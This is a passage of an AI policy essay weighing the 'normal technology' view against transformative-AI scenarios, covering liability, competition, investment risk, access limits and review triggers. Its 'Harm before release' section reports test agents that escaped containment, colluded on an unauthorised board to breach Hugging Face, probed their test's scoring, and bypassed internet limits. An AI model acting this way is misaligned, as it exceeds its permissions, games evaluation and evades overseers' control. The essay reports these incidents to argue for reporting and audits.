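Jotwell's reviewer reads the normal-technology argument as leaving room for laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Many existing laws also apply to AI. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit alleging that its software automatically rejected female job applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over. The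 government sued under a 1967 age discrimination law, which it could apply without defining AI.

Product liability needs more changes, because a person injured by an AI system may be unable to show what went wrong inside it. New European Union rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two limits of liability: the cause of a harm can be hard to establish, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

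Sector regulators can set rules before anyone gets hurt. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as protections against doctors using AI irresponsibly. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn against classifying a whole sector as high-risk. An insurer might use AI to read scanned forms and to reject claims, and rejecting claims needs much more scrutiny than reading forms.

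Competition policy is the most urgent of these tools, because keeping a market open is much easier than breaking up a dominant company later. Ramzanali (2025) notes in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two thirds of the cloud computing market. They also design chips, build models and invest in AI companies, and he says cloud providers have given those AI companies priority over other start-ups when allocating computing resources.

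Ramzanali compares this to American railways, which he says controlled 90% of the coal market at the start of the twentieth century. States, and then Congress, passed laws against discriminatory pricing. He suggests similar rules for cloud companies, requirements that make it easier to switch providers, and, if necessary, forcing companies to separate their cloud business from their other businesses.

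### Getting more from a small gain

Narayanan advises governments to "promote diffusion, not innovation". A government that followed this advice would put more effort into helping hospitals use existing AI well than into subsidising a slightly better model.

When the possible gain from AI is small, the cost of adoption can take up much of it. Suppose that training, new software and disruption cost 2% of output. If AI added 3% to output, 1% would be left, and halving the cost would double that to 2%. If AI added 50%, halving the cost would only raise what was left from 48% to 49%. In absolute terms, adoption still matters more if AI is transformative. If adoption stopped halfway, the economy would miss out on 1.5% of output when the possible gain was 3%, and 50% when it was 100%.

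Faster adoption is also valuable. If AI eventually adds 3% to output and adoption rises at a steady rate, completing adoption in twenty years instead of forty would produce extra output totaling 30% of one year's GDP. For the United States, that is about $9 trillion, without discounting later years.

Narayanan recommends investing in the complements of automation, meaning things that become more valuable or necessary as automation increases. His examples are AI literacy, workforce training, digitisation and open data, and energy infrastructure. Companies tend to invest too little in some of these because others share the benefit. A city that puts its planning records online, for example, helps every builder and architect who uses them. Open records and a more reliable electricity grid would be useful even if AI fell short of expectations.

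Regulation can help too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the American ESIGN Act of 2000 built trust in online transactions by making electronic signatures legally valid, and that clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. Clear rules on who pays when AI makes a mistake might similarly reassure a hospital that is waiting to see whether courts will hold it responsible.

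But more use of AI isn't always an improvement. If both sides in a lawsuit use it to file more motions, adoption rises but clients gain little. Governments should therefore measure results, such as how quickly and accurately an office decides benefit claims, rather than how many employees use AI. This recommendation is also an inference, but public services show why results matter. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Yet governments are slow to offer chatbots of their own, so people already ask commercial ones about taxes and welfare, with less accountability for the answers.

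### What $730 billion a year would have to earn

Companies are investing as if AI's effects will be large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. Not all of this is for AI, but other companies are also spending heavily on AI.

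To keep spending about $730 billion a year, the four companies would eventually have to earn at least that much from it after paying for electricity and staff. If the equipment lasts six years and investors want a 10% return, they would need about $950 billion a year. That can be compared with the labour savings that economists project, because employers won't pay more for AI than it saves them. This rough calculation applies two American projections to the whole world, which produces about $120 trillion a year:

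| Projected gain | Worth per year | Share needed to earn $950 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu, 0.66% after ten years | $0.8 trillion | 120% |
| Arnon, 1.5% by 2035 | $1.8 trillion | 53% |
| Arnon, 3.7% by 2075 | $4.4 trillion | 21% |

On Acemoglu's figures, the investment couldn't pay off even if employers paid AI suppliers everything they saved. On Arnon's figures for 2035, suppliers would need more than half of the savings for it to pay off, which would be hard if they competed on price. They could earn more from advertising, entertainment or products that neither projection includes, or they could cut their spending. But if AI's effects stayed modest, they would not support this level of investment for long.

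Investors could also lose heavily if transformation is merely delayed, because chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete long before the 2040s. A crash would therefore be weak evidence that AI's effects will stay modest. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, but railways went on to transform the country.

The losses matter to governments because much of the money is now borrowed. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a Financial Times report, puts the combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest data-centre companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all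 bonds issued by investment-grade companies.

The International Monetary Fund sees "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than expected or bring smaller economic gains, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* (2026). Either could cause a sell-off. Less investment would also slow the economy directly, because AI spending has helped offset the effects of high energy prices and war in the Middle East.

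Some deals could make the losses worse. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that agrees to spend the money on chips, the chipmaker's sales depend on its own investment. If the AI company then gets into trouble, the chipmaker loses both a customer and the value of its stake. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such circular deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue.

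Vamvakidis and Wu propose limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, including higher capital requirements for banks that lend to these sectors and caps on the share of their lending that goes there. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Yet on the same day, the Bank set out plans to reduce capital requirements for some British lenders. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that these plans would free up about £100 billion of lending. There may be good reasons to help banks that mostly lend at home, but the change would leave them with less capital to absorb losses if an AI crash spread.

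Households can also end up paying for data centres through their electricity bills. If a utility builds power lines for a data centre that then closes or never opens, its other customers may have to cover the cost. In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved rules that make large new data centres in one utility's area pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Other regulators could adopt similar rules in the early 2030s, before AI companies' plans change.

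### Old suppliers and old systems in the 2040s

If AI stops changing the economy much, its leading suppliers may face fewer challengers. Suppose a government agency pays $10 million a year for an AI system and replacing it would cost $30 million. Over a ten-year contract, the supplier could charge almost $3 million a year more than a rival before switching would save the agency money. Making data and software easier to move between suppliers would reduce that premium, but the agency has to write this requirement into the contract before it depends on the system.

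The systems will also age. If 3% of a welfare office's cases each year stop resembling its model's training data, about a quarter will no longer resemble it after ten years. Old systems can fail badly. The British Post Office, for example, introduced its Horizon accounting software in 1999 and was still using it in 2025, even though courts had wrongly convicted hundreds of people partly on the basis of its faulty figures. English courts generally presumed that computers worked properly, which made it harder for defendants to challenge the evidence.

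An AI system whose mistakes are harder to explain could be worse than Horizon, which wasn't AI. Agencies could budget for a replacement when they buy a system, retest it every year on recent cases, and keep staff who can do the work without it. They should also avoid all depending on the same supplier. Milliken and Seers (2026) report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank gave financial companies similar advice after failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services.

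The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve certain high-risk uses of AI before the executive branch can start them. Congress could go further and make each approval expire after five years, so officials would have to show that the system still worked. This would suit decisions about policing or benefits, but for routine tasks it would create excessive bureaucracy, which Narayanan warns against, as he does hasty adoption.

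### Precautions that prove unnecessary

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that special powers over AI could become permanent. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Licences for AI models could meet all three conditions if a president imposed them by emergency order. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would then want similar control over the next powerful technology.

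One of their examples is encryption. In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of strong encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. Court rulings and government decisions later undid most of the restrictions. But in 2015, long after the restrictions had lost their purpose, researchers found that many websites still supported the weak encryption designed to meet the export rules, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

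Other emergency measures have never ended. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The American government can also order inventors to keep patent applications secret for a year at a time, and in recent years more than 6,000 such orders have been in force. If governments restrict AI models or keep test results secret in the 2030s, they could set an end date for these measures and require a public vote to extend them. Renewal can become automatic, as it has with the Iran emergency, so the law should also require new evidence that the danger remains.

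Kapoor and Narayanan think investment in resilience would be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation. They don't estimate the burden of either, and they admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Their argument is a good reason to make restrictions temporary, but it doesn't show that every restriction is a mistake.

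Work on catastrophic risk could still be worthwhile if AI's economic effects stay modest. A $1 billion annual programme that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 0.01 percentage points prevents as much expected damage as it costs, whether AI adds 3% to GDP or doubles it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities for AI, but AI's effect on GDP cannot be used in place of an estimate.

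The right priorities depend on why the effects are modest. If AI is less capable than people expected, some dangers will be smaller too. But if AI is very capable and slow human work limits its economic effects, attackers could still use it to find software flaws or design a pathogen. In that case, governments could spend less on preparing for an economy without workers, but they would still need to protect hospitals, power grids and laboratories.

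## Policies that make sense under either endpoint

Governments can justify several measures without knowing which endpoint is coming. For example, hospitals and power grids need protection either way, because attackers can use AI without waiting for others to adopt it.

### Weak links and sudden damage

Jones argues that weak links may speed up AI's risks because an attacker can cause great damage by breaking just one. Growth, by contrast, accelerates a lot only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

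The weak-link formula shows how lopsided this is. Suppose that payment services make up 2% of GDP, that σ is 0.5, and that nothing else in the economy changes:

| Output of payment services | Effect on total output |
| --- | --- |
| Becomes unlimited | Rises by 2% |
| Doubles | Rises by 1% |
| Halves | Falls by 2% |
| Falls by 90% | Falls by 15% |
| Falls by 99% | Falls by 66% |

The economic loss also depends on how long the damage lasts. A 66% fall in output would cut a year's output by about 0.5% if it lasted three days and by more than 5% if repairs took a month. Backups and fast repairs are therefore valuable even if they prevent no attacks. The formula may overstate the harm because people could pay in cash or settle up later, but it may also understate it because it leaves out panic and deaths.

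Damage to one link can spread far. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

In his slides, Jones recommends using the years before AI's largest effects to prepare for them. He thinks the United States could easily justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, on AI safety. He compares this with Covid, when the country in effect spent 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He also asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money to subsidise safety, because AI companies don't bear all the risks they create.

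At Jones's value of $10 million per life, spending $100 billion a year would break even if it prevented 10,000 expected deaths a year, or about one for every 34,000 Americans. His slides leave out how well the spending would work. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can calculate the expected deaths, because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to base the calculation on. This objection is weaker for spending that also protects people from ordinary hackers and natural pandemics, whose harms are much better known.

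### Harm before release

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They conclude that policymakers can worry less about how fast capabilities improve and focus on how people use them. Several incidents in 2026 are hard to reconcile with this.

In July, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved. Two METR employees and a contractor then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over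 several days on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

Other companies' tests went wrong too. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent in training got round limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

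Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent with working tools and internet access is already deployed, even if only its developer uses it. But then deployment begins inside the AI company, before any customer or sector regulator has a say. The incidents also weaken their argument that systems will have to prove themselves in less critical settings before anyone trusts them with important decisions, because the agents did their damage during tests, which are supposed to be one of those settings.

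Their case for defences outside the AI system is stronger, since Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was behind it. METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The agents' attack on another company is worrying because nobody had asked for it, but it is weak evidence that such systems would seek lasting power.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Its technical report describes agents using an internal software tool to communicate in unexpected ways in May, then causing an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and that its agents had also reached other outside systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI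 announced its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Existing reporting rules might not cover an AI model's escape from its developer's control if the escape appears harmless. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Another clause covers some models that deceive their developers, so an escape that appears harmless might still qualify. A broader rule would include near misses during testing and training. Pilots in the United States have been able to send NASA confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

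A report is more useful if an independent investigator can find out why the incident happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to examine, among other things, whether agents deceived people, whether a particular training run encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

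### Resilience and limits on access

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that will still help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions about AI are wrong. They first call for better evidence. They say researchers know remarkably little about how attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it may miss failures that journalists don't hear about or don't find interesting.

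They also want governments to invest in resilience, which means limiting both the chance that a shock causes harm and the damage if it does. They consider early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government "no regret" policies because these would help however AI develops.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about policies that promote competition and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These policies would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies carefully while preparing to change course. But a later change of policy could only restrict future models, because a government can't recall an open model once people have copied it. Governments should therefore test open models for dangerous abilities before release.

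Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation policies, such as requiring licences to build powerful models or banning open ones. They argue that governments couldn't enforce these policies for long, and that they would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. If three independent security systems each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.8% get past all three. But if all three rely on the same AI model, any attack the model fails to detect gets past all of them.

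Restrictions can also fail suddenly. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that somebody steals or reproduces a restricted model, the chance that the restriction lasts five years is 33%. If it failed, a country that had relied on it would have few other defences against attackers.

In their essay on extraordinary intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent for openness. These tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download many of them. Defenders have benefited most, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, and that teenagers could once bring down major websites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

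Limits on access to advanced AI make most sense when defenders need longer to prepare than attackers need to copy a new capability. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that attackers could use advanced AI to kill thousands or millions of people. But she rejects indefinite limits because a capability quickly gets cheaper after someone first achieves it. She compares this to a world where making a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch only large stockpiles, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

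Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and attackers getting it. Governments could use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, prepare to make vaccines quickly, and help power companies improve their security. They could lengthen the buffer by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier or by briefly delaying wider access.

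Suppose defenders secure a tenth of the remaining vulnerable hospitals each month. After six months, 53% of the original group would still be vulnerable, and after a year, 28%. Delaying attackers' access to the capability from month six to month twelve could therefore nearly halve the number of hospitals exposed when they got it. If nobody did the security work, the delay would only postpone the attacks.

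Anthropic created such a buffer in April 2026 by tightly restricting the release of Mythos, a model that it said could cripple parts of the internet. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in leading Wall Street firms to discuss how to prevent attacks on banks. Large banks have security teams that can use a few months' warning, but a small hospital may need money and outside help to act on one.

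Toner disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan less than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time, but doubt that restrictions can gain more than a few months. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to limits on access, which become less practical as more companies develop advanced AI.

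A few months to prepare helps more against some dangers than others. Software companies can often fix a flaw in days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and give to people. Toner excludes the risk of losing control of AI systems from her argument because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. To address that risk, governments need to know what developers are building before it is released.

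### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three authors of *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

Their agreement depends on strong AGI, their term for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027* accepts that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because people will probably be able to switch to other work when AI automates a task. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They don't expect this, because they think AI would have to learn from the real world to become that capable, and that this would limit the pace. *AI 2027*'s median estimates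 for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor later said more about the endpoint than they had in their original essay. They expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines took over most physical work. But they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. These views fit a delayed transformation better than lasting but modest change, although they leave open how much richer people would become.

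Both camps agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and would not let current systems autonomously control data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They also support protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and want governments to watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret.

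Their most important proposal, in light of the 2026 incidents, is for independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during training as well as at the end. An auditor who examined only finished products could easily have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The two camps want some of these policies for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside controls to keep working as AI improves, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail against superhuman systems unless someone solves alignment. The two camps also reached no agreement on two of the most divisive choices, whether to restrict open models and whether to share the ownership of capital.

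Agreement hasn't produced much legislation in Washington either. As of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that included outside auditors, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. But the accord is voluntary, and companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

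### The cost of choosing wrongly

Better forecasts of AI's capabilities might not settle which policies governments need. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining. The public supported these and also wanted broader measures, such as a job guarantee and universal basic income.

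Governments can instead compare how serious different mistakes would be. The ratings in this table are illustrative judgements, not measurements. For the first three measures, the two mistakes are going without the measure if a slow transformation occurs and adopting it if effects stay modest.

| Measure | Cost of error if a transformation comes slowly | Cost of error if effects stay modest |
| --- | --- | --- |
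| Incident reporting | High without it: companies repeat each other's mistakes as people rely more on AI | Low with it: some unnecessary paperwork |
| Outside audits | High without them: governments depend on companies' own accounts of very powerful systems | Low with them: fees and some delayed releases |
| Wider capital ownership | High without it: many people may lose wages and own little else | Moderate with it: higher taxes or debt to buy assets that earn ordinary returns |
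| Strict access limits | High either way: limits may entrench a few owners, while their absence may help attackers | High with them: less competition and slower adoption, often for little protection |

Incident reporting and audits are the easiest policies to justify. If ten AI developers each paid $20 million a year for audits, the total would be $200 million, or about 0.03% of what the four largest technology companies expect to invest this year. Audits could still do harm if small developers had to pay the same fees, or if governments took a clean report as proof that a model was safe. Fees that rise with company size would help with the first problem.

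Widening ownership through a public fund costs much more, but the money isn't wasted if AI disappoints, because the fund still owns shares. If AI shares fell by half and nothing else changed, a fund that owned only AI companies would lose 50%, while one with a fifth of its money in them would lose 10%. A fund that buys the whole market therefore suits both endpoints better than one that buys only AI companies, although it would gain less if AI companies took most of the profits.

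Strict access limits are the only measure in the table with large downsides under both endpoints. In a slow transformation, they could contribute to gradual disempowerment by leaving a few companies or officials in control of essential machines. Briefly delaying access to a specific dangerous capability has much smaller downsides, particularly if defenders can use the model in the meantime.

### Review dates and triggers

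Governments can limit the harm from early policy mistakes by deciding in advance when to reconsider each policy. A review date requires lawmakers to reconsider a policy after a fixed time, while a trigger changes the policy when something specific happens, such as a failed safety test. Reviews also let lawmakers respond to developments that nobody thought to include in a trigger.

Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. The delay gives auditors time to train and agree on methods, but developers could release several more generations of models before the first mandatory audit.

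The European Union's AI Act also introduces its duties in stages. Bans on some uses applied from February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

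The European Commission had first proposed something closer to a trigger, with the high-risk rules starting after it confirmed that companies had the technical standards they needed to comply, and by the new dates at the latest. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but can arrive before the standards are ready. Companies can also lobby to postpone them again.

The Act also requires the Commission to review the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Four years is a long time for a rule based on a computation threshold, since better algorithms can quickly make the threshold outdated. Tax and ownership policies need less frequent reviews, because the economic indicators that could show which endpoint is more likely change little in a year or two.

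Rules triggered by dangerous capabilities shouldn't depend on economic data. For example, if an agent reaches an outside system during a test, a law could require its developer to stop similar tests until an independent investigator has checked the fix. OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its work in September, but it also decides for itself when to resume. A law could also require extra security at DNA suppliers once tests show that a model helps novices make dangerous viruses.

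Economic triggers for policy should combine several indicators, since any one can be wrong. Suppose a government tracks three, such as capital's share of national income, AI's share, and how quickly machines take over a fixed list of tasks. Each indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real transformation, and their errors are independent. If the government acts only when at least two agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3% and the chance of detection rises to about 90%.

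This calculation assumes that errors in the indicators are independent. A recession or an investment boom could distort all three at once, so governments should also require the signal to last for several years. Independent agencies should collect the data, because AI companies have an interest in the result.

When a trigger is met, governments should first respond with a measure they can reverse. For example, a public wealth fund that buys 0.5% of the country's capital each year could move to 1%, then slow down again if the trigger was no longer met. Lawmakers also have to choose what happens if they miss a review. Reporting rules that impose little burden could continue automatically, but strict limits on access should expire.
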